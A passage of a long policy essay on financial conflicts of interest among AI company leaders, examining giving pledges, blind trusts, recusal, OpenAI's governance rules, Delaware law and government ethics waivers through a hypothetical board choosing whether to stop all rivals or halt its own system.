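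Even if the founders keep the pledge in full, each will have 20% left, which was worth $5.7 billion in early December. The company's own rules also discourage a complete sale. A founder keeps a say in the group's controlling vote only by holding at least 2% of the shares they had at the offering (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the December price, that minimum was worth more than $550 million. Divestment is supposed to let conflicted people keep their jobs, but under this rule a founder can give away 98% of the stake and keep power, while one who sold everything to become disinterested would lose their say in the vote.

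### Whether money promised to charity still biases a donor

A founder who plans to give her money away has less personal reason to want more of it, but she still has some. If the hypothetical chief executive pledged 80% of her stake, $1.6 billion of the $2 billion gain from Option A would go to charity and she would keep $400 million.

But at her level of wealth, charity may be the main reason to want more money. Another $400 million would hardly change how she lives. If she believes a good charity can save a life for $5,000, then $1.6 billion could save 320,000 lives, and she might feel a duty to secure the money. She and her colleagues would be less likely to question this motive than a selfish one, because it would seem admirable rather than embarrassing.

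In principle, a consistent altruist should resist the temptation, because she must also count the people whom Option A endangers. About 8 billion people are alive, so if Option A raised the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 1 in 25,000, it would kill more people on average than her donations could save. But nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely. An honest expert might put it at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and a donor with plans for the money has a reason to find the lower figure more convincing.

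The effect could be stronger for Anthropic's employees, about half of whom take part in its donation program. The company matches the pledged shares of longer-serving employees three for one, so a one-dollar rise in the share price can bring their chosen charities four dollars per pledged share. The company's own charitable fund can also grow with the price. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the value rises 50% above a baseline, and that the next threshold would be near $124.50 a share. The stock closed less than $4 below that on 3 December.

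The federal conflict-of-interest statute addresses part of this problem by treating an organization's financial interests as an official's own if she serves as its director or trustee, with no exception for charities. An official who moved her shares into a foundation and sat on its board would therefore still have a conflict. The chief executive's pledge would do more to make her disinterested if she irrevocably gave the shares to charities she did not control and they sold them before any decision came up. She would also have to let the charities decide how to spend the money, which many donors would find harder than giving it away.

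### The case for letting leaders keep their shares

Mint explains that boards of listed companies usually restrict their executives' outside investments and tie much of their pay to the share price, to give them a financial reason to advance the company. On this view, Altman's problem is that he owns too little of OpenAI. A chief executive with $10 billion in her own company has little reason to steer its money toward a fusion startup, and she will lose heavily if a scandal or a careless product launch destroys customers' trust. Lock-ups strengthen this incentive, because an owner who cannot sell for a year has to care what the shares will be worth by then.

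The argument works well for decisions whose costs fall mainly on the company, such as acquisitions, supplier contracts, ordinary product safety and much of the spending on security. Leaders might handle all of these better when they own shares, and a rule that forced every AI executive to sell would give up that benefit.

Owning shares is a poor incentive for caution when the damage could exceed the company's value. Suppose the chief executive can release a system that has a 90% chance of raising the company's value by 20%, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the company and does $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. For simplicity, suppose success brings outsiders no benefit.

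| | Success (90%) | Disaster (10%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's 1% | Gain of $2 billion | Loss of $10 billion | Gain of $0.8 billion |
| Company | Gain of $200 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Gain of $80 billion |
| Everyone else | No change | Loss of $20 trillion | Loss of $2 trillion |

The release is a good bet for her and her stockholders but a terrible one for the rest of the world. Her shares cannot fall below zero, so she would lose the same $10 billion even if the damage came to $200 trillion. She might still hold back out of fear for her reputation, freedom or life, but a leader without shares would have those reasons too.

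In the choice between Options A and B, owning shares gives her a reason to protect the company's lead, which the board has to weigh against everyone else's safety. A board could reasonably pay its leaders in stock while they make ordinary decisions and require them to sell before a decisive one, but it would have to recognize the decisive one months in advance.

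## Can a blind trust hide a founder's stake?

A founder who puts her shares in a blind trust knows exactly what she put there, and the federal rules take account of that. A chief executive who does not want to sell $10 billion in shares might still offer to use a blind trust, because she would keep her wealth and the board could tell the public that she no longer knew what she owned.

### How the ethics office approves a trust

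Under the rules in the eCFR, an official proposes an institution as her trustee, and no single person may own or control more than 10% of it. She may interview candidates about their record, but she may not choose an industry or set the split between stocks and bonds. The proposed trustee then sends the Office of Government Ethics a letter describing its past and present dealings with her and her family.

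Her lawyer drafts the trust from the office's model document, and the office's director must certify it before anyone signs. Within 30 days she files the signed agreement and a list of the assets she transferred, and the public can see both. The trustee then sends her a few required reports. Any other message between them must be in writing, and the office must approve it beforehand. These messages may cover only cash payments, her general financial needs, assets that a new law forbids her to hold, and an order to sell an original asset that conflicts with duties she has since taken on.

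No public office does this work for AI companies. A board could copy the rules into an executive's contract, but someone independent of her would have to approve the trustee and read the letters. The company's lawyers would be a poor choice because they usually report to the chief executive.

### Why the trust is not blind at first

The assets a founder puts into a blind trust count as a conflict of interest until the trustee reports that they have been sold or are nearly worthless. The trust therefore works by slow divestment, and the founder is blind to its holdings only once those original assets are gone. The trustee decides when to sell them, and the rules set no deadline.

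Suppose the chief executive's trustee sells $500 million of her company's shares every month and the price stays the same. After 18 months the trust would still hold $1 billion of them, and Option A, which stops all rivals, would still bring her $200 million. The trustee would need 20 months to sell all the original shares, but her board has only a week to decide.

Several rules could delay this further. Assets must be free of restrictions on their sale unless the ethics office approves an exception, so a founder bound by a year-long lock-up might have to wait. If her company keeps paying her in stock, each new block of shares she transfers is another original asset. An owner also may not pledge her interest in the trust's property, which would be awkward for Sam Altman, who has used startup shares as collateral. His many private holdings are also a poor fit. The Senate Select Committee on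 Ethics' *Qualified Blind Trusts and Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) advises that business organizations are typically not ideal trust assets, because a trustee generally cannot manage and control them entirely.

### Bill Frist's hospital shares

Bill Frist won a US Senate seat in 1994. His father and brother had helped found HCA, a large chain of for-profit hospitals, and its stock made up most of his wealth. He put his HCA shares in blind trusts in 1995 and moved them to new ones in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frist Addresses Sale of Stock in Family's Healthcare Company*. When critics said he should recuse himself from health legislation, his spokesman replied that the Senate's ethics committee had let him keep the stock and vote. The spokesman said Frist had gone "the extra mile" by using a blind trust (Los Angeles Times' *Frist's Possible Conflicts Seen as No Problem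 Under Senate Rules*).

In January 2003, soon after becoming majority leader, Frist told a television interviewer that the trust was "totally blind" and that, as far as he knew, he owned no HCA stock. The Washington Post's *Letters Show Frist Notified Of Stocks in ‘Blind’ Trusts* later reported that two weeks before the interview, a trustee had written him that one of his trusts had received HCA shares worth between $15,000 and $50,000. He also had reason to think that the trusts held much more. When he set up the new trusts in late 2000, the trustees disclosed that one held at least $5 million in HCA stock and that seven others held more than $1 million each. By the time of the interview, they had told him of only one sale, of 14,781 shares.

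The trust agreements required the trustees to tell Frist about additions and sales, so their letters to him broke no rule. CBS News' *Frist Was Updated On Blind Trust* reported nearly two dozen such letters between 2001 and July 2005. Frist caused at least one of them himself. An aide said he had inherited the HCA shares added in 2002 and transferred them to the trust, according to a press article reposted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

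In June 2005 Frist ordered the trustees to sell all his HCA stock. He said he did so only to remove the appearance of a conflict. Kathleen Clark, a law professor, asked how he could have known to give that order if he did not know he owned any. The trustees finished selling by 1 July, two weeks before the share price fell 9%. Federal investigators spent 18 months investigating possible insider trading. They brought no charges (CBS News' *Frist Won't Face Insider Trading Charges*), and their closing letters "essentially cleared him of wrongdoing", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No charges as Frist stock inquiry ends* (2007).

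The case is therefore weak evidence that Frist abused his position, but good evidence that blind trusts can fail to hide holdings from their owners. Ten years after he first used one, Frist still knew enough about his largest holding to order its sale. Sheldon Cohen, Walter Mondale's trustee when Mondale was vice president, described a better result to CBS News. Cohen said that when Mondale left office and told him to sell everything, Mondale "had no idea what I was holding".

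### What the chief executive would learn from her trustee

If the trustee kept the chief executive's shares, the chief executive would know, because she would have received no notice of their sale. She would still have the same financial reason to prefer Option A. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Model Qualified Blind Trust Provisions* (2025), the trustee returns everything in the trust to her when it ends, including any gains from her decisions as chief executive. She can also revoke the trust early.

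A trustee who sold all her shares would have to notify her and the ethics office, and the notice would be public. The rules require no such notice for a partial sale, but she could detect one from the figures the trustee must send her for her tax return, which include capital gains. She paid almost nothing for her shares, so if the trustee sold a third of them, she would see a gain of about $3.3 billion that could hardly have come from anything else.

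The trust's total value, reported each quarter, would also help her estimate how much company stock it still holds. Suppose the company's share price rises by 20% in a quarter. If the trust's value rises from $10 billion to $12 billion, the trustee has probably sold nothing. If it rises only to $11 billion, about half the money is probably in something steadier, such as government debt.

She can learn that the trust has sold the shares without harm, since the purpose is to end her stake in the company. But she would owe the same $2.4 billion in tax as if she had sold them herself, and she would have waited longer. The trust would have about $7.6 billion left to reinvest.

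### How neutral is a broad stock fund in 2026?

Once the trustee has sold the founder's original shares, the trust is blind only if she can't guess what the trustee bought instead. That was easier when no single industry dominated the stock market. By April 2026, AI stocks made up nearly 45% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies (investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026)). If her trustee bought a fund tracking that index, she would again have a large stake in AI, and she could assume this without being told.

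The share depends on what counts as an AI company. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* puts the information technology sector alone at 37% of the index. A much broader count by BestBrokers, reported in Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* (2026), places 218 companies and 62% of the index in the "AI value chain".

| What counts as AI | Share of the index | Part of her $7.6 billion | Her loss if those stocks fall 20% |
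|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology sector (Cambridge Associates) | 37% | $2.8 billion | $560 million |
| AI stocks (investingLive) | About 45% | $3.4 billion | $680 million |
| AI value chain (Compare the Cloud) | 62% | $4.7 billion | $940 million |

These losses are smaller than the $2 billion she stood to gain from Option A, and they give her a different incentive. She profits from shares in her own company when it beats its rivals, but with a broad fund she also owns part of those rivals and the companies that sell them chips, so stopping the rivals could cost her money. She would have a financial reason to oppose anything that slows the whole industry, including a general halt that might be the safest choice. A slowdown could also affect companies outside AI, since Goldman Sachs expects AI infrastructure spending to account for about 40% of the index's profit growth in 2026, according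 to Digital Today.

Federal rules also offer a qualified diversified trust, which limits this kind of exposure from the start. The owner may put in only securities that are easy to sell, with no more than 5% of the portfolio's value in any one company and 20% in any one sector. The initial portfolio may not include companies with substantial activities in the official's main area of responsibility. In return, the conflict-of-interest laws do not apply even to the assets the owner put in. A founder with all her money in one company could not use this trust. Even a portfolio that copied the S&P 500 would break the 20% limit if information technology counted as one sector.

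The Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (2012) justifies the diversified trust by assuming that an official's actions are unlikely to affect any company or sector enough to materially raise the value of the whole portfolio. That assumption is reasonable for most officials but doubtful for a decisive action, which could change the value of almost every company at once. A trustee could reduce the problem by holding government debt, but the federal rules don't allow the owner to tell the trustee to do so. A board that wanted its chief executive to hold only government debt could require her to buy it, and she would then not need a blind trust.

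### Profits, votes and the executive's job

A shareholder has a right to profit from her shares and a right to vote them. The model trust leaves the profit with the owner and gives the vote to the trustee, who may also elect and remove directors. Dario Amodei did the reverse when he moved shares into donor-advised funds, giving up their value but keeping the votes.

Taking away the chief executive's vote would do little in the example. She has only 1% of the shares, and her power over Options A and B comes from her job and her seat on the board, which a blind trust does not affect. A founder with enough votes to control the company would give up much more, but the votes would then go to a bank whose duty is to look after the founder's money. If stockholders had to choose between the two options, the bank would have a reason to vote for the one that raised the share price. (Anthropic's Long-Term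 Benefit Trust is a different kind of arrangement, because it holds power over a company and not anyone's private wealth.)

### Who could use a blind trust

Very few officials use blind trusts. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Information Collection Renewal* (2025), a notice from the Office of Government Ethics, reported no active qualified trusts in the executive branch and predicted about one new trust a year from 2026 to 2028. The office estimates that drafting one takes 100 hours at about $300 an hour, or $30,000, so cost can't be the main reason the wealthiest officials avoid them. They're probably rare because an official whose trustee must sell the original assets anyway can usually sell them herself, defer the tax and buy diversified funds. The Senate committee similarly notes that a trust may be unsuitable when selling a single asset would be acceptable.

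Outside directors with varied portfolios are better candidates for a blind trust. Suppose one of the two directors without stock in the company has $20 million spread over 60 listed companies in many industries. She sells her shares in the few AI companies among them and puts the rest in a diversified trust, whose terms bar the trustee from buying shares in AI companies later. No holding is worth more than $1 million at the start, so if a decision raised the value of any one of them by 20%, she would gain at most $200,000.

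She could still own shares in a power company that supplies a data center, or in a bank that lends to a rival. As the trustee replaced her original holdings, she would gradually lose track of which such companies she owned shares in. She would then find it hard to favor them even if she wanted to, and she wouldn't have to leave the boardroom whenever the board discussed one.

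## Can a conflicted leader step aside, and who is left to decide?

A chief executive who still owns her shares when a decisive action comes up can recuse herself. She can do so in a day without owing tax, and recusal is the only one of the three remedies that meets the one-week deadline in the trillion-dollar example. But full recusal takes away far more than her vote, and someone without a conflict has to make the decision instead.

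### What full recusal requires

Under the federal rules, recusal covers preparation as well as the vote. If the chief executive followed them, she could not vote on Option A, which stops all rivals, or Option B, which halts the company's best system for a year. She could not decide when the board discussed the options or which alternatives it saw, because directors might never consider a one-month halt if her staff drafted only A and B. She also could not choose or edit the forecasts and safety tests in the board's papers, or lobby directors or senior staff in private, since a phone call the night before can influence the decision more than a vote and leaves no record.

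Someone other than the conflicted leader has to decide which matters the recusal covers. US agencies often use a screening arrangement, in which a named colleague checks incoming work and sends conflicted matters elsewhere. If the chief executive screened her own work, she could define the conflict narrowly. For example, she might stay out of the vote on Option A but keep running the security review that recommends it.

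Recusal is harder in a company than in an agency. Almost everyone who could gather evidence for the board reports to the chief executive, and many of them also own stock. For the recusal to be real, the board would have to put the safety, finance and legal staff working on the decision under someone else's authority. That person would also need a say in the staff's pay and promotion after the recusal ends, or the staff would have reason to fear the chief executive's return.

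Company boards usually let a director with a conflict of interest keep positions at both companies. In *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023), Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School says the normal protocol is for the director to disclose the conflict, then leave the room and not vote when the matter comes up. Critics object, Chia notes, that the director still has confidential information about both companies.

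### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

OpenAI once had a stricter rule about votes. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership that offered investors and employees a capped return and was controlled by the board of its nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including those about payouts.

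The board had eight members at the time, so at most three could have held stakes, leaving at least five free to vote. But the announced rule covered only voting, so a director with a stake could still propose a deal or argue for it. The rule also counted only stakes in the partnership, so Sam Altman, who had no direct equity in OpenAI, could vote no matter how much he owned in its suppliers. It was also unclear from the announcement whether indirect stakes counted. Reid Hoffman, for example, sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor.

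Meyer reports that two directors later handled outside interests differently. Hoffman resigned in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology. Adam D'Angelo stayed, although he ran Quora, whose product Poe gives access to chatbots from OpenAI and others. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave if the board thought it necessary.

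After a review of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, but outsiders could not easily check the policy. Since its founding, OpenAI had told US tax authorities that any member of the public could review its conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them, OpenAI said its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*.

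The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The 2019 voting rule appears in neither the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lists California's conditions, nor *Our structure*, OpenAI's description of the new arrangement. A version of the rule may survive in an unpublished policy.

Under the new conditions, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition. The 2019 rule barred directors with a financial stake from voting, whereas this one lets them vote but requires them to disregard the money. Nobody can observe whether they do, so the public has to rely on what Fung and Thompson call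 the honesty claim.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, welcomes the condition in its *November update* but regrets that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. The memorandum also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, with no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board itself decides who meets that standard.

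One of the new safeguards, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, is stronger. It can halt the release of a system even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. When the restructuring took effect, every other director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board, though one of them was due to leave the company's board within a year.

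### Altman's recusals on Helion and Reddit

Altman's dealings with the fusion company Helion show how much an executive can do while formally recused. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Altman was recused from decisions about Helion when he proposed the $500 million investment that OpenAI refused. Staff who considered the request doubted Helion's technology, but some employees avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

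Altman also asked SoftBank to join an earlier Helion funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and SoftBank invested in Helion. A recusal that covered only OpenAI's own decisions would not have prevented that request.

In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer asked Altman what his recusal meant in practice. Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*.

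Altman kept to his recusal as he defined it. The federal definition counts a recommendation as taking part, so a US official who made a recommendation and then stepped aside would have recused herself too late. This does not show that Altman broke a rule, because the federal rule does not bind him and OpenAI's rule is unpublished.

The Reddit case is harder to judge because OpenAI's board asked Altman to take part. He had a large stake in Reddit when OpenAI and Reddit negotiated a $200 million data deal in 2024. He testified that the talks grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board wanted him there because he had the most context. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", since other people were in the room and the board had the final say. Musk's lawyer called it an "obvious conflict".

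The board had a real reason to use Altman as a negotiator, but a negotiator shapes the terms, and directors who see only the final draft cannot tell what more he might have won by pushing harder. They could have asked him to brief another negotiator and then step aside, which would have let the board use most of his knowledge while removing most of his influence.

The trial did not settle whether either recusal was adequate, because the jury rejected Musk's suit on other grounds. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, it did so on 18 May 2026 because the statute of limitations had expired. Congress may still learn more, since the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. These should include the 2019 rule and any document that replaced it.

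The committee's letter also points to a problem with finding a replacement for Altman. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and in Altman's family fund. A Reuters report cited in the letter put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at nearly $30 billion. If Altman stepped aside and Brockman took over, Brockman could have a larger financial conflict than Altman.

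### Can a board separate AI from the rest of its business?

Recusal works only if the board can separate the conflicted matter from everything else the leader does. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, doubted that boards could do this with AI when she commented in 2023 on directors of large technology companies who also backed AI startups. Hoffman, for example, sat on Microsoft's board after co-founding Inflection AI, which made a rival to Microsoft's assistant. Minow told Meyer that staying out of particular briefings or votes was unlikely to be enough, because AI issues "concern every aspect of operations and strategy". She thought such directors should give up one of their two seats.

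David Berger, a veteran Silicon Valley lawyer, explained that companies often invite directors with conflicts of interest onto their boards because those directors know the industry so well. The companies must decide whether that knowledge is worth the risk that a director will misuse what they learn.

Minow's objection is strongest for a director with a rival business, who could profit from almost any strategy paper. But a chief executive whose wealth is in her own company has a financial reason to handle most ordinary business well. She could keep running the company and step aside only from a decisive action.

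But the preparation for Option A might begin a year before the vote, with orders for extra chips, a new security team and talks with officials, all of which could look like routine business. If she stays in charge of them, by the final week she may have made one option easy and the other impractical, but if the board removes her from all of them, she has little of her job left. The board would therefore need to decide well in advance which kinds of action it considers decisive, and appoint someone else to watch for early preparations.

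### What exclusion changed on US drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies, so their votes offer some evidence of what happens when a group excludes its conflicted members.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At those meetings, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% of members recused themselves. Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes at 76 meetings about specific drugs, leaving out everyone with a conflict. The result became less favorable to the drug in most of these meetings, but the majority did not change in any.

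In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analyzed a larger set of votes, 15,739 cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011, and grouped the members by whose money they had taken.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the drug's sponsor, compared with members without ties | Chance of a favorable vote, if a member without ties has a 50% chance |
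|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

Neither study proves that the money changed anyone's mind, since a company may hire experts who already like its drugs. Still, members with ties to both sides showed no clear bias, which is what one would expect if money mattered.

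Exclusion may still be necessary despite the unchanged majorities in Lurie's study, because the recount removed conflicted members' votes but not their arguments, which may have persuaded others. People with conflicts were also a minority on those committees. In the trillion-dollar example they hold five of the seven seats, so excluding them would put different people in charge of the decision. Most of the consulting arrangements in Lurie's study were worth $10,000 or less, while the chief executive stands to gain $2 billion. Pham-Kanter's results suggest particular caution about her, because all her wealth is tied to one company. An investor with similar stakes in several rival developers might judge more evenly between them, although she would still have a reason to favor the industry.

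Excluding people with conflicts can also deprive a committee of its most knowledgeable members. Congress relaxed the FDA's conflict rules in 2012, partly because the agency was struggling to fill its committees. The problem could be worse at a frontier developer, where only a few dozen people may understand the new system, and nearly all of them own stock. The two directors without stock would have to hear from them. They could put written questions to the chief executive and her scientists, record the answers, and ask an outside expert to look for errors. This is less than full recusal, because her advice would count as participation under the federal rules. But she would not choose the questions, see the draft decision or join the directors' discussion of it.

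### When everyone has a conflict

If the company had paid the two remaining directors in stock options, all seven would have had a stake. Courts have long faced a similar problem, and they use the rule of necessity, which lets a conflicted judge or official decide when nobody without the conflict is available.

The leading US case is *United States v. Will* (1980). A group of federal judges sued over laws that had stopped or reduced their cost-of-living raises in four successive years, citing the constitutional ban on cutting judges' pay. Every federal judge who could hear the case, including the Supreme Court justices, had money at stake, and a federal law told judges to step aside in such cases. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway under the rule of necessity, because otherwise the claimants would have had no court to go to. It traced the rule to an English case of 1430 and held that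 Congress had not meant to abolish it. The justices struck down the laws for the two years in which the raises had already taken effect and upheld them for the other two.

Directors who wanted to choose Option A could claim the same necessity, but their position is weaker. No other court could have heard the judges' claim, while a board can appoint new directors or ask a government to decide. The judges also had a case that somebody had to resolve, whereas nobody obliges a company to stop its rivals. And the judges published their reasons, in a dispute over salaries that Congress could still raise later if it thought they had ruled badly.

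The rule offers better support for a short halt. If a system looks dangerous tonight and nobody disinterested can act before morning, conflicted directors should be free to switch it off for a few days while they find someone who can decide. The halt is easy to reverse, and most of them would lose money by it. Supporters of Option A would reply that a few days may be too long if a reckless rival is about to finish its own system. That risk is a reason to choose a substitute decision-maker in advance, because a board that doesn't can create the necessity it later relies on.

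### Delaware's procedures and the seven directors

Delaware law allows a company to approve a deal when its board is conflicted, and the 2025 amendments to section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law made this easier. If most of the directors have a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors can approve the deal or recommend it to the board. The committee must know the important facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Disinterested stockholders can also approve the deal by a majority of the votes they cast, if they have the facts and nobody coerces them. Without either approval, a court decides whether the deal is fair to the company and its stockholders, as it must be. For most deals with a controlling stockholder, either approval now gives strong protection from lawsuits, whereas courts generally required both before 2025.

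Section 144 would not govern Options A and B directly, but a board could copy its procedures. The outcome would then depend on who counts as disinterested.

| Directors | Under Delaware's definition | Under OpenAI's 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with 1% | Can vote, because all stockholders share the gain | Cannot vote |
| Two other executives with stock | Can vote | Cannot vote |
| Investor with most of her money in a rival | Probably cannot vote | Cannot vote, if she also has a stake in the company |
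| Other investor | Can vote | Cannot vote |
| Two directors without stock | Can vote | Can vote |

Six directors could vote under Delaware's definition, but only two could under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI's rule would also have prohibited this board from the start, because it allows only a minority of directors to hold stakes, and five of these directors do.

A committee of the two directors without stock is therefore the best of Delaware's procedures here, but it is fragile. If one of them fell ill or turned out to have a hidden conflict of interest, the committee would drop below the minimum of two. If they disagreed, neither option would pass, and the company would keep running the system that Option B would halt. The board could avoid this by deciding beforehand what happens if the vote is tied. The other five directors would also help create the committee and set its powers, so they could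 limit it to a yes or no vote on Option A and keep some of the control over the agenda that they were supposed to give up.

A stockholder vote would be worse. It is meant to protect stockholders from a director who gains at their expense, but under Option A the director and the stockholders would all gain together. If stockholders judged on the public's behalf, each would have the same kind of conflict as the chief executive. The vote would also come too late, because Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting. In a listed company, the notice would also warn rivals.

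A court would review the decision for fairness to stockholders rather than to the public. Because all stockholders would gain from Option A, a judge could find it fair to them even if it endangered everyone else.

### Why later review cannot repair an irreversible act

Courts usually review conflicted decisions afterwards. This works for most company deals because a judge can cancel a contract, return shares or order a director to pay back her profit. After a decisive action, these remedies would mostly be useless. Suppose a judge ruled a year later that the board should never have chosen Option A. She could order the company to stop interfering with its rivals, but by then they might have lost their staff and investors, and the company would have had a year's lead.

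A company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most 5% of a disaster that caused $20 trillion in damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters directors least from taking the largest risks.

At OpenAI, an attorney general can at least act for the public. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Under California's memorandum, OpenAI's nonprofit must give that state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of headquarters out of California. The California Attorney General did not require similar notice before OpenAI uses a new system against its rivals. A court can block a plan in advance only if someone entitled to sue learns of it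 in time, and the board in the example has just one week.

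## What happened when governments used these tools on people they needed urgently?

Governments, like boards, find that the people who know most about a decision also have money in it. They have often wanted such a person quickly, and have usually made an exception to their own rules to get one. Four cases show how this works: David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and crypto; Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the UK's AI taskforce; Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary in the 2008 financial crisis; and Moncef Slaoui, who led the US Covid vaccine program.

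### How a government makes an exception

Under the federal conflict-of-interest statute, the official who appoints someone can waive a conflict after deciding that the person's stake is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of their work. For outside experts on federal advisory committees, the test is instead whether the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict.

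The US government can also hire the person as a special Government employee. Any day on which such employees are paid or do more than trivial work counts toward their 130-day limit. According to a letter to Sacks from eight members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), they may take pay from a private employer for time they spend working for the government, which ordinary employees may not. Congress accepted looser rules for them because they were supposed to leave soon.

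### David Sacks's crypto waiver

Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks would be his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks was a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he had co-founded, and he wanted to split his time between the firm and the White House. He was allowed to do so, and the government did not pay him. He called the dual position "exactly what I requested", according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

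Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally (Weiss, 2025). They had owned Bitcoin and other currencies, and Sacks had also held stock in the crypto exchange Coinbase. On 5 March 2025 the White House gave him a waiver for his remaining holdings. It covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (The Lever, *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*), so he could work on rules for the whole industry.

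The White House acknowledged that he could affect the value of his own investments. It reasoned that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies were less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The percentage is relevant because a very rich person has less reason to care about a small part of a fortune. But the White House did not publish the total value of his investments. If they were worth $2 billion, Fortune (2025)'s estimate of his net worth, 3.8% would be $76 million. A 20% rise in the value of those stakes would bring him about $15 million, a small gain for him but a very large one for almost any other official.

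In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren also asked Sacks for the exact dates of his sales and for documents. On 2 March 2025 Trump had announced a national crypto reserve, and the prices of the currencies he named jumped before falling back. Sacks wrote the same day that he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began. Craft had also invested in Bitwise, which manages a crypto index fund whose five largest holdings were the five currencies Trump had named. Two days after the announcement, Craft updated its website to show that it had left Bitwise in January. If Sacks's account is right, he gained nothing from the jump through these holdings, and a dated record of the sales would have been the easiest way to prove it.

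### The AI waiver and the 449 investments he kept

The White House gave Sacks a second waiver, which covered AI. He and Craft were selling their stakes in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI under that waiver. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest.

The New York Times nevertheless counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held directly or through Craft, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Both figures could be right, because the White House and the newspaper classified the companies differently. The waiver listed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Those 438 included Palantir, a data analysis firm that advertises AI for automating decisions, and 41 companies with "AI" in their names. The White House argued that many of the software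 companies did not yet materially use AI in their main business, but it conceded that many probably would.

That concession matters because Sacks was advising on the industry's future. A software company that barely uses AI today may gain a lot from policies that make AI cheaper and more common. A conflict-of-interest review that sorts companies by their current business will miss much of what an AI adviser stands to gain.

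Sacks opposed limits on exports of US chips, and in May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 AI chips, mostly made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could earn as much as $200 billion from chip sales. Some White House officials feared that China would gain access to the chips. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the deal and that he wanted all US technology to succeed.

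The delay in publishing the second waiver made Sacks's position harder to judge. The New York Times dates both waivers to March 2025, but the White House did not post the AI memo online until 13 June, according to Axios (2025). If those dates are right, the public waited at least ten weeks to read it, and Sacks negotiated the Emirates deal during that time.

### Critics, Sacks's defense and his present job

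Kathleen Clark, the law professor who had questioned Bill Frist's sale of hospital shares, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in an interview with Michigan Public (2025) and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. In the version broadcast by Alabama Public Radio (2025), she compared the waiver to a presidential pardon. Like a pardon, a valid waiver protects an official from prosecution, in this case for taking part in the matters it covers. Unlike a pardon, which normally forgives something already done, a waiver gives permission in advance and can set limits.

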